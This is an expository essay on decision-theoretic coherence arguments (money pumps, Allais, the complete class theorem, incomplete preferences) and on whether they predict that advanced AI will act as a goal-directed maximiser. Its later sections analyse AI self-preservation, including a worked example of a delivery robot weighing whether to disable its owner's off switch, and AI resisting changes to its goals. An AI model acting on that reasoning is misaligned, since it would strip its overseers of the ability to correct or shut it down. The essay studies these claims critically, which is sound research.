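Another route to Bayesian choice comes from statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied rules for turning data into actions, without assuming that the statistician had a prior. He called a rule *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. With the robot's original sensor, four possible rules have these expected utilities:

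| Rule | If the bridge is open | If the bridge is closed | Best when the prior for "closed" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 10 | −10 | below 0.09 |
| Obey the sensor | 8.8 | 2.6 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Always take the detour | 4 | 4 | above 0.77 |
| Do the opposite of what the sensor suggests | 5.2 | −8.6 | never |

Obeying the sensor beats doing the opposite in both states, so the last rule is inadmissible. The other rules are admissible, and each maximises expected utility for some prior. The *complete class theorem* generalises this. If there are finitely many states and some technical conditions hold, including that the agent can choose between rules at random, then every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior.

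Wald's theorem assumes much of what Savage derived. It takes as given the utility of each act in each state and the probability of each report in each state, and it scores a decision rule by its average utility over the reports. The proof derives only the prior. The theorem therefore can't be used to persuade someone who doubts that expected utility is the right way to value a gamble.

### A description is not a mechanism

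A machine could obey the sensor with a single wire that turns the wheels when a light goes red. It would store no credences or utilities, yet its behaviour would maximise expected utility for the robot's utilities and any prior between 0.09 and 0.77. A representation theorem shows that a utility function can describe preferences of a certain form, but not that the agent computes that function or that the numbers in the description correspond to anything inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms while its actual beliefs and desires differed from the derived ones, and that a different formula might match its psychology better.

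A representation theorem shows what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, but showing that a rational agent should obey those axioms takes a separate argument. Decision theorists often treat the axioms as self-evident. Bradley doubts that they can be relied on in this way. In his view, general principles and judgements about particular cases should each be adjusted to fit the other, and two people who do this carefully may end up with different theories.

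### Trades that cost the agent something for nothing

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms is irrational, as Dutch book arguments are meant to do for the probability axioms. A money-pump argument describes a situation in which an otherwise rational agent that violates an axiom pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole situation in advance. Gustafsson gives such arguments for completeness (the most contested axiom), transitivity and independence, and what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity.

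Suppose a robot with a bridge pass prefers a bridge pass to a tunnel pass, a tunnel pass to a ferry pass, and a ferry pass to a bridge pass. A trader offers to swap the bridge pass for a ferry pass, and then the ferry pass for a tunnel pass. The trader then charges $1 to swap the tunnel pass for a bridge pass. The robot accepts each offer because it prefers what it gets, and ends with its original pass and a dollar less.

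This works only on a robot that ignores later offers. A robot with foresight uses *backward induction*, working out what it would do at the last offer, then at the one before, and so on. It sees that it would accept the third swap, so taking the second would leave it with a bridge pass and a dollar less. It would rather keep the ferry pass, so it stops after the first swap, having paid nothing.

In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, the trader asks for the money first:

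| Offer | If the robot accepts | If the robot refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 and the trader leaves | Bridge pass, $1 poorer | It faces offer 2 and would end with a tunnel pass | Accepts |
| 2. Swap for a tunnel pass | Tunnel pass | It faces offer 3 and would end with a ferry pass | Would accept |
| 3. Swap for a ferry pass | Ferry pass | It keeps the bridge pass for free | Would accept |

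The robot pays a dollar to keep a pass that it could have kept by refusing every offer. An older design, from Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), also works against a robot that uses backward induction. But it requires the robot to expect that it will choose rationally later even after it has chosen irrationally, and that assumption is hard to defend. In the newer design, accepting any offer ends the trading, so the robot has to expect rational choices from itself only at points it could reach without choosing irrationally.

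Preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. Someone who cares only about taste may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives two ways to turn this into a cycle. One adds a small cost to break the ties, but Gustafsson admits that assuming a cost always breaks a tie is already a special case of transitivity. The other uses a spinner with three sectors and three gambles, which pay, sector by sector, 3, 1 and 2 lumps; 1, 2 and 3 lumps; and 2, 3 and 1 lumps. Each gamble ties with the next in two sectors and beats it in one, and the last does the same against the first. If winning in one sector and tying in the rest makes a gamble better, the person's preferences form a cycle that a trader can exploit.

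The money pump for independence uses gambles. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because if $0 has utility 0, the first requires the utility of $3 million to be less than twice that of $1 million, and the second requires it to be more.

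The agent owns a ticket that, with probability two thirds, entitles it to a coin toss for $3 million. A trader asks for $100 to go away. If the agent refuses and wins the right to the toss, the trader will offer to swap the toss for a certain $1 million. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It prefers its current one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying $100, so it pays. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both to pay and to swap.

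This argument assumes the same foresight and self-trust as the pass example, and it shows only that the agent must not *reverse* its preference when the chances shrink. The theorem requires the agent to keep a strict preference rather than become indifferent. To show this, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity, and the principle that worsening one prize makes a gamble worse.

As with Dutch books, there is a partial converse. The essay *Money pumping* proves that if an agent obeys independence and trades one lottery for another that it prefers, at least one outcome of the next random draw leaves it strictly better off than if it had not traded. No series of willing trades is therefore certain to return the agent to its starting point.

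### Sticking to a plan

All these pumps assume that the agent judges each choice only by what it can still get. Gustafsson calls this *decision-tree separability*. An agent that practises *resolute choice*, a policy associated with the philosopher Edward McClennen, rejects this assumption. It can plan to refuse every offer, carry out the plan, and keep its bridge pass without paying, even though its preferences are circular. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection.

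Gustafsson replies that such a robot has to do something irrational at the third offer, where it prefers the ferry pass. If it refuses anyway, it acts against its own preference. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it escaped by giving up the circular ones, which is what the argument is meant to support. It might instead value not being a money pump as an end in itself, but then it lets an opportunity it no longer has affect its present choice, like someone who keeps spending on a failing project because of the money already spent.

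The reply about changed preferences seems right. The others are less secure because they assume that a rational agent evaluates single choices rather than whole plans, which defenders of resolute choice deny. *Money Pump with Foresight* grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser and argues only that rationality does not require resoluteness. Money-pump arguments are therefore strong against agents that decide afresh at each step but much weaker against agents that can stick to a plan.

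### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous objection to independence in 1953. Picture a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with a choice between P and Q and a separate choice between R and S:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
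| S | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose P over Q because P's payout is certain, and S over R because both will probably pay nothing and S has the larger prize. But on tickets 1 to 11, P pays the same as R, and Q pays the same as S. Tickets 12 to 100 add the same expected utility to both options in each comparison, so an expected-utility maximiser who prefers P to Q must also prefer R to S.

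One reply is that people who choose P and S have made a mistake, which they can see more easily by using the table. Savage first chose this way too, but changed his mind after laying the gambles out by ticket. This reply defends the theory as advice about how to choose, but the theory still predicts people's actual choices poorly, and not everyone who sees the table is persuaded.

Another reply is that the table omits regret. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel worse than simply getting nothing. If so, the $0 under Q is a different outcome from the $0 under S, and the choices no longer break the axiom. But with fine enough descriptions of outcomes, any choices would fit the axioms. To avoid this, Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as different only when rationality does not require indifference between them. Someone then has to decide whether the regret is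 reasonable, and the axioms do not settle that.

Gustafsson also builds a money pump for these choices. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent either Q or R, so that its overall chances are 50 per cent for $1 million, 5 per cent for $5 million and 45 per cent for nothing. After the toss, it would pay $200 to swap Q for P, or R for S. These swaps would leave its overall chances unchanged but make it $200 poorer. Foreseeing this, the agent accepts an offer before the toss to pay $100 and make no later trades.

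The argument assumes that a gamble is worse if it offers the same chances but less money, which cautious people also accept. Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, holds a stronger version of this principle. Her remaining reply is to deny that the agent should judge the later swap separately from the rest of the decision tree. The dispute is then again about whether rationality applies to choices or to plans.

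### Continuity and unlimited utilities

Of the axioms, continuity has the weakest support from money-pump arguments. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse any chance of death, however small, for a second bar. The usual reply is that people do accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy sweets. An agent that refused any such risk would pay a fixed price to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, and the same price if the chance were a thousand times smaller. Gustafsson finds this close to exploitation, but the agent does get a lower risk for its money. He cites a rule that puts avoiding the worst outcome above everything else. The rule satisfies the other three axioms, and an agent that follows it can't be money-pumped into a sure loss.

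A different problem arises if utilities have no upper limit. In the *St Petersburg gamble*, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the prize is 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. If the prizes are in units of utility, the expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Daniel Bernoulli's answer in 1738 was that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, which makes the gamble's value finite when the prizes are 2ⁿ dollars. But if utility is unbounded, someone can raise the dollar prizes until the utilities double again.

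The agent then prefers any chance of playing this game, however small, to any fixed outcome, which contradicts continuity. The game is also worth more to the agent than any prize it offers, so whatever the agent wins, it would give up the prize and pay a fee to play again. But playing again for a fee is worse than the game it started with.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids the contradiction because, in the form given above, it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Savage's axioms also cover infinite gambles, and they imply that utility is bounded.

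Restricting the theorem to finite gambles does not remove the oddity. If the robot's utilities had no upper limit, it would give up the detour, worth a certain 4, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an outcome worth more than about 14 trillion, even if it otherwise had to turn back. This choice is consistent with all four axioms. Some philosophers accept the result, which they call *fanaticism*, and others set an upper limit on utility. A limit makes the agent very cautious near the top. If the limit is 20 and the agent is sure of 19.9, it will refuse a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of any better outcome and a 1 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.

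The agent could also ignore probabilities below some threshold. That breaks independence, since a tiny chance of a good outcome would then be worth no more than no chance at all. It also makes the agent's choices depend on how someone divides the risks. An agent that ignores each of a million small dangers in turn can accept a total danger that it would have refused as a single risk.

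## Whether the theorems predict how advanced AI will behave

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about how an agent ought to choose, but some writers on AI safety use them to predict how a highly capable machine will choose. That prediction needs further support, because an irrational machine will stay irrational unless something in its design, training or surroundings changes it.

### The coherence argument

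The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Yudkowsky developed it in "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" (2019). Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxis. The full argument runs:

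1. If an agent's choices do not maximise expected utility, some series of choices will cost it something it values and gain it nothing.
2. Such losses make an agent less capable, so the design, training and competition that produce advanced AI will remove them.
3. Advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. For most utility functions, an agent does better if it keeps running, holds on to its resources and prevents changes to its goals.
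5. Advanced AI will therefore tend to do these things, even when its owners object.

The argument concerns only a machine's behaviour, not how it works inside. Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than premise 2. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) quotes a summary in which he expects strong optimisation to remove the inconsistencies that take little enough computation for humans to foresee. People could not then predict a specific mistake of this kind that the AI will make, though it might still make some.

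### What the cited theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited for premise 1 states it:

| Result | What it takes for granted | What it proves about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms | Nothing |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy their own axioms | Nothing |
| Cox | Conditions on plausibility | Nothing |
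| Dutch book theorem | Credences that set betting prices | Credences that break the probability axioms allow a sure loss |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A rule that fits no prior does worse than some other rule |

Money-pump arguments link violations of the axioms to losses, but they rely on assumptions about how an agent looks ahead and whether it sticks to plans. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. Thornley thinks an advanced AI could lack complete preferences and still avoid every such loss by remembering which options it had turned down.

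Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any proof that an agent which avoids some kind of self-inflicted loss must be consistent in some way. For example, suppose an agent has a price for swapping any state of the world for any other, and would never pay on balance for a series of swaps that returns it to where it started. If it would pay to go from A to B, and from B to C, it must demand money to go from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but observed that it rules out only circular preferences, which falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah also argued that nobody can list every assumption when putting a theorem into ordinary English. Thornley answered that leaving out the completeness assumption matters because the conclusion depends on it.

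They agreed that if an agent already has complete and transitive preferences, the complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated choices with maximising expected utility. Premise 1 therefore holds for agents with such preferences.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works well enough for predicting behaviour. He rejects premise 1 because of the continuity axiom. An agent can violate continuity by paying a fixed price to avoid even the tiniest risk, and no known series of trades guarantees such an agent a loss.

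Bales doubts that developers would always remove this trait. An AI built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 would not necessarily succeed, since the AI could look for a better use of the £100. Bales suggests either using more general models that drop continuity or keeping it as a simplifying assumption. The simpler model may still be useful, but the threat of exploitation would not justify assuming continuity.

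### Whether optimisation would remove every exploitable preference

Premise 2 is somewhat plausible because engineers work to make systems more capable, increasingly with AI's help, and companies keep the systems that perform best. Bales accepts that these pressures will probably make advanced AI less exploitable, but denies that they will make it completely unexploitable.

Institutions under heavy competition often remain exploitable. Suppose a company board has three members who vote by majority:

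| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, although no member has circular preferences. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because the danger is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals follow the axioms more closely than people do. One possible reason is that a more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes, and so has more preferences to keep consistent. He describes both observations as suggestive, not decisive.

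His main argument is that removing inconsistencies from an AI's preferences takes time that developers could have spent making it better at spotting fraud. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone discovers it and can use it. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only a trader with access to the mineral can profit from them. An AI that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to lies, threats and people who know more about the stock market.

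Exact maximisation over a detailed description of the world also requires an infeasible amount of computation. A system that only behaved as if it did the calculation would still need some way to get the same answers. It could simplify its picture of the world or approximate the answers, but closer approximations take more computation.

An AI may have a reason to leave inconsistencies in a successor it designs. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it gives the successor consistent preferences that rank A above C, the successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the first AI prefers C.

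One reply to the point about hypothetical traders is that an agent can lose resources without an enemy. The taxi passenger wastes money without any swindler, and similar choices arise in everyday life. This is a good reply, but it supports removing only those mistakes that occur naturally and waste resources. Bales similarly concludes that developers and competition will push AI towards expected-utility maximisation, most strongly in common situations and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. That conclusion is weaker than premise 2 but close to Yudkowsky's claim about mistakes humans can foresee.

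### Every behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if advanced AI did act as if it maximised expected utility, we might not be able to predict anything about its behaviour from that. Shah argued that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility if the utility function can rank whole histories of the world.

Suppose the robot pays a dollar to go from the bridge to the tunnel, a dollar to go from the tunnel to the ferry, and a dollar to return to the bridge, travelling in a circle like Omohundro's taxi passenger. The robot still maximises utility if we assign 1 to the history in which it makes exactly this trip and 0 to all others. The same method works for a creature that just twitches on the ground, an example Grace (2021) uses to explain the objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Some preferences about histories are not contrived.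 Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah as arguing that, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising some utility function does not imply goal-directed behaviour. The comment accepts this reasoning as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and pursuing goals.

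The objection does not refute the first three steps, but it makes their conclusion empty, so premise 4 has to restrict the utility function. Bales adds that the credences need restricting too. A robot that believed circling the river would deliver its parcels could circle for ever while maximising an ordinary utility function.

Ngo examines the obvious restriction, which is to let utilities depend only on the state of the world at each moment. Paying $50 each for trips from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back to San Francisco then looks inconsistent, provided the traveller could have stayed put. He finds several difficulties:

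- No coherence theorem requires utilities to depend on states instead of histories.
- No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although a capable agent would usually have reasons to do so.
- The restriction excludes reasonable goals. Someone may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and no single moment need contain a record of whether this happened.
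- A traveller never returns to exactly the same state. They are older, have new memories and may be sunburnt, so a sufficiently fine description makes every choice consistent again.

People normally ignore changes like sunburn when they judge whether a choice is consistent. Ngo concludes that the restriction works only if outcomes are grouped by the features people consider important, and that the theorems do not provide this grouping. He has since lost confidence in his two definitions but stands by the general point. He prefers to ask directly whether an AI is goal-directed, an admittedly subjective notion.

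Defenders reply that training can supply the restriction. If developers grade a system on later results, training will penalise policies that waste resources by going in circles, so a utility function that rewards circling is unlikely to survive. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how developers train the system. Defenders have to show that the training makes the system choose actions for their results, and that it continues to do so outside the training environment.

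### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell, in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, show that the idea has content once utilities concern something specific. They assume that:

- the agent always knows the current state, and that state together with its action fully determines the next one;
- a policy chooses an action from the current state and the time;
- value depends only on the state at a final time T, with no rewards along the way.

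If every final state were equally good, every policy would be optimal. The theorems show that some policies are optimal only in that trivial case, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices contradict one another across all the final states, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.

Suppose the robot can move between a depot, the north bank and the south bank, or stay where it is, at every step:

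| Policy | Values of the final place for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| Go to the depot from anywhere and stay there | The depot is at least as good as the others, for example 1, 0, 0 |
| Stay at the depot or on the south bank, but leave the north bank for the depot | The depot and south bank are equally good, and the north bank no better, for example 1, 0, 1 |
| Always stay where it is | All three are equally good |

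(The examples give the depot first, then the north bank and the south bank.)

The robot that always stays put could leave the depot for the north bank but doesn't, so the depot must be at least as good. It could also leave the north bank for the depot but doesn't, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies to the south bank.

To prove the general result, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from time T. The value V of a state at time t is the best value the agent can reach from it:

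V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over every state S′ reachable from S in one step

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. If it picks A over B from one state, and B over A from another state at the same time step, A and B must have equal value. The final states that the policy reaches from A and B must then also have equal value. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. Otherwise, one can group the tied states and rank the groups by the policy's choices, which gives values that are not all equal and for which the policy is optimal.

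The proof does not need a trader or a money pump. It also extends to policies that are only nearly optimal, where contradictory choices imply that two values are close instead of equal. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it barely covers uncertainty. The proof fails if the agent cannot see the current state, because giving each earlier state a value in this way no longer makes sense. The theorem also doesn't derive credences.

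Wentworth and Lorell reply to the triviality objection that coherence always concerns utility over some particular thing. If the designer may choose rewards for every step, any policy is optimal for some rewards. But the theorem does constrain behavior when an agent acts now to influence a state far in the future.

This answers the objection that coherence has no content, but it doesn't show that coherence alone predicts what AI will do. A robot that always stays put may be sensible if it values saving its battery at each step, or if its owner wants a robot that never moves without an instruction. The theorem shows only that the robot isn't trying to reach a preferred final place. Whether training will produce systems that care about distant outcomes is a separate question.

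### From maximising utility to protecting oneself

Staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping one's goals unchanged are often called *convergent subgoals*, because agents with different final goals could all find them useful. The argument for them depends on comparing expected utilities, and the result depends on those agents' goals.

Suppose the robot delivers 20 parcels a day and its owner will switch it off permanently tonight. It could spend half of today trying to disable the switch. The attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and success would give it another 300 working days.

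| What the robot values | Expected utility of working normally | Expected utility of trying to disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each parcel delivered today | 20 | 10 |
| 1 for each parcel, up to a total of 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 for each parcel it ever delivers from now on | 20 | 10 + 0.1 × 6,000 = 610 |
| The same, minus 1,000 for tampering with the switch | 20 | −390 |

All four robots maximise expected utility, but only one tries to stay switched on. Bales would call its utility function *broadly scoped*, because it covers a long period and has no point at which the robot has enough. His own example is an AI that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, by anyone, at any time or place.

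The same calculation applies to protecting goals. If the owner planned to reprogram the robot to deliver newspapers, the robot that counts all future parcels would lose those deliveries, just as it would if it were switched off. Ngo gives a general reason to expect capable agents to resist such changes. An agent with no power loses nothing when its utility function changes, but an agent that could already arrange the world perfectly can only do worse by its current standards. This argument also assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the change.

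Premise 4 therefore holds only if the AI has broad goals, a utility function that does not penalise the methods involved, and beliefs that give resistance some chance of working. The axioms imply none of these conditions. Tarsney's method of drawing utility functions at random, described earlier, is one way to estimate how common such goals might be, but developers do not choose goals at random. Bales suggests looking for likely goals by studying current training methods, or by asking whether simple utility functions are more likely to arise. He adds that researchers may learn more from knowing an AI's likely goals than from the expected-utility formula.

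### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour but denies that this makes it irrelevant, because pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest. She also thinks that consistency depends on what happens inside an agent, so inventing a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent is consistent.

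Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave. Suppose the program has preferences for gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, rather than simply liking this sequence of purchases. Then the program, its developers and its user all have a reason to change how it chooses.

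Grace expects such a program to end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. If a creature values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and not develop a new desire for some exact sequence of trades. It will then work against itself less and pursue its goals more effectively. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directedness, and so at least weakly towards danger.

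She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and a system with nothing like preferences inside it may not be directly subject to the pressure. She also grants that an inconsistent creature, judging by its own standards, might not want to reform, a difficulty Bales illustrates with the AI and its successor. Her conclusion avoids the triviality objection because it is about probabilities and internal causes, but it needs evidence about whether a given AI has internal preferences and what happens when they conflict.

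*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum essay that its author presents as low-confidence speculation, objects more broadly that fixed utility functions are the wrong model for complex minds. It argues that people and animals have values whose influence depends on context, and that training shapes many such influences rather than replacing them with one function that the system maximises everywhere. On this view, a mind could learn to stop its values from interfering with one another without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

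One critic answered that such a mind could refuse to change itself and still build a separate machine that maximises a fixed utility function. The essay's author replied that nobody knows how to design a capable maximiser directly, and that the search methods now in use do not produce one. The critic thought this might change, since a designer could put an existing mind inside a loop that scores its plans. After this exchange, the pressure Grace describes could still make a system more consistent, but it is less certain that the system would ever reach the ideal.

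### Does expected utility theory make predictions?

Much of this disagreement stems from a question about evidence. In a transcribed online conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether Yudkowsky's confidence in expected utility theory is justified. Ngo asked for successful predictions made in advance. He accepted that the theory fits many familiar facts, but warned that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen.

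Yudkowsky answered that the theory does make predictions, but they seem too obvious to count. It predicts that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and combine these preferences and beliefs when they act. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the theory predicts that they will look for a way around it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, but he argued that it is still evidence for evolutionary psychology, because without natural selection organisms might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills.

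Yudkowsky also predicted that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Ngo replied that this prediction had not yet been tested, and that he wanted one that had already succeeded. He said that deep theories usually have unexpected uses, and gave the applications of the central limit theorem as an example for probability. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could cite every successful algorithm built on expected utility, but he considered that too easy a win because it would not show that such calculations occur inside advanced AI.

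They also disagreed about what to do without better evidence. Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, so anyone making forecasts had to rely on theories fitted to known facts. He compared this to being lost in a forest without a map and still trying to work out which way is north. Ngo agreed that one should make a guess, but thought Yudkowsky was ignoring a warning sign, namely the lack of advance predictions.

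Yudkowsky is right that a theory can gain support from facts people already knew, if other theories would have led them to expect something else. But his examples mostly support a loose claim, that capable agents weigh what they want by how likely they are to get it. Many agents that break the axioms do that too. The examples give much less support to the exact expected utility formula, or to the claim that an AI will care about distant outcomes.

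John Wentworth, who co-wrote the toy theorem, responded to the exchange by proposing a test on bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane fats and other resources, and it can often turn one substance into another and back again, but doing both wastes energy. Wentworth predicted that at any given time one can assign a value to every substance in the cell, including the molecules that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

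Suppose turning A into B uses one unit of energy, worth e, and turning B back into A uses another. If the cell runs both reactions, the values must satisfy

A + e ≤ B and B + e ≤ A

Adding these gives 2e ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy has positive value. The cell should therefore suppress one of the reactions, depending on which substance is scarcer. With many substances the prediction is less obvious, because one set of values has to fit every active reaction.

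A prediction about expected utility, rather than utility alone, would involve stored resources such as fat. The value of a stored resource should equal its average value across the environments the organism may meet next, using the same weights for every resource. Wentworth said he had worked this part out less fully and had seen no experimental results for either prediction.

He also expected some exceptions, because cells burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly, especially in signaling networks. If researchers found a cycle that seemed wasteful, he would predict that it had a use they didn't yet understand. A reader complained that this seemed to protect the theory from failure. Wentworth replied that looking for such a use and not finding one would be a "very big strike" against the theory. That makes the proposal testable in principle, though researchers would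 need to agree how long to search before counting a cycle as waste.

A good result would support a version of premise 2, that long and intense selection removes daily waste of an organism's resources. It would be weaker evidence about rare situations, where Bales expects inconsistencies to survive. It would not test premise 4, because the values in Wentworth's model describe how a cell uses its chemicals, and an AI could use its resources just as efficiently whether it wanted to deliver today's parcels or every parcel from now on.

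## Preferences that no single utility function represents

Expected utility theory gives a single value to every outcome an agent might face, as Wentworth's prediction does for every substance in a cell. This is possible only if the agent can compare any two options, an assumption called the completeness axiom. Philosophers have long doubted that rationality requires completeness. Some alignment researchers now hope to use incomplete preferences, because a machine that maximises a single utility function often has a reason to resist shutdown.

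### Indifferent or unable to compare

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that even after a lot of thought, you may have no preference between losing your hearing and losing your ability to walk. If you were exactly indifferent, adding £10 to one option would make you prefer it, but the £10 may well make no difference. In that case, the options are incomparable rather than equally good.

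Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, calls preferences with this structure "mildly sweetened" and considers them common. Another standard example compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson distinguishes two readings of this example. The person may lack a preference, or it may be indeterminate which preference they have. He argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity depends on which reading is right.

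Suppose the delivery robot values both the parcels it delivers and hours of quiet for the people along its route. An hour of quiet is worth at least half a parcel and at most two, but nothing in the robot's values fixes the exact rate. It can choose between three plans for the day:

| Plan | Parcels | Quiet hours | Utility if an hour is worth 0.5 parcels | Utility if an hour is worth 2 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
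| A | 20 | 2 | 21 | 24 |
| A+ | 21 | 2 | 22 | 25 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 18 | 30 |

A+ is worth more than A at every permitted rate. B is worth less than both at the low rate and more than both at the high rate, so the robot cannot rank B against either. If the rate were exactly 1, A and B would each be worth 22, and the extra parcel would make A+ better than B.

A set of utility functions, one for each rate, represents these preferences. The robot prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks the first higher. This representation replaces completeness with a weaker requirement, that someone could fill in the missing rankings without breaking the other axioms.

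The set of utility functions does not determine what the robot should do when the functions rank its options differently. A permissive rule allows any option that no other option beats on every function. A stricter rule allows only options that are best on at least one function. The permissive rule allows a compromise plan with 16 parcels and 5 quiet hours, but the stricter rule does not, because at every rate either A+ or B beats it.

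### Swaps that lose a parcel

Suppose the robot starts with plan A+ and a dispatcher offers to swap it for B. The robot may accept, because it has no preference between them. The dispatcher then offers to swap B for A, and the robot may accept that too. If it accepts both swaps, it ends with one fewer parcel and no more quiet than at the start, although neither swap gave it something worse than what it held.

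The robot could have avoided this loss by refusing either swap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down, which rules the loss out. After swapping A+ for B, a robot with this policy refuses A and keeps B.

This policy needs memory but no foresight, so it does not help when the offers come in the opposite order. A robot that starts with A may refuse B without knowing that the dispatcher would have offered A+ in exchange for B. Thornley's *Caprice Rule*, which he explains in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, also covers this case. The agent rules out any whole series of choices that is worse than another available series, and may choose arbitrarily among the rest.

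| How the robot chooses | Possible results if it starts with A+ and can swap for B, then A | Possible results if it starts with A and can swap for B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily, whenever it has no preference | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Swaps only for something better | A+ | A |
| Arbitrarily, but never takes anything worse than what it turned down | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule | A+ or B | B or A+ |

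Only the Caprice Rule avoids ending with A in both cases. It does so without ranking B against A or A+.

### A committee with vetoes

The policy of swapping only for something better comes from Wentworth's "Why Subagents?". He describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over every swap. The committee never makes a swap that leaves any subagent worse off, but it can miss an improvement that it could reach only by first swapping to an incomparable option.

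Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that such a committee would tend to complete its preferences. In their example, John and David order a pizza together. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

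They can do better by making a deal in advance. Suppose that on a hundred evenings they will have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on another hundred they will have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they agree to accept ten offers of each kind, they will eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom on ten fewer evenings and pepperoni on ten more. Both prefer that. They can keep extending the deal until they always accept one kind of offer, and from then on they behave as if they had a preference where they previously had none.

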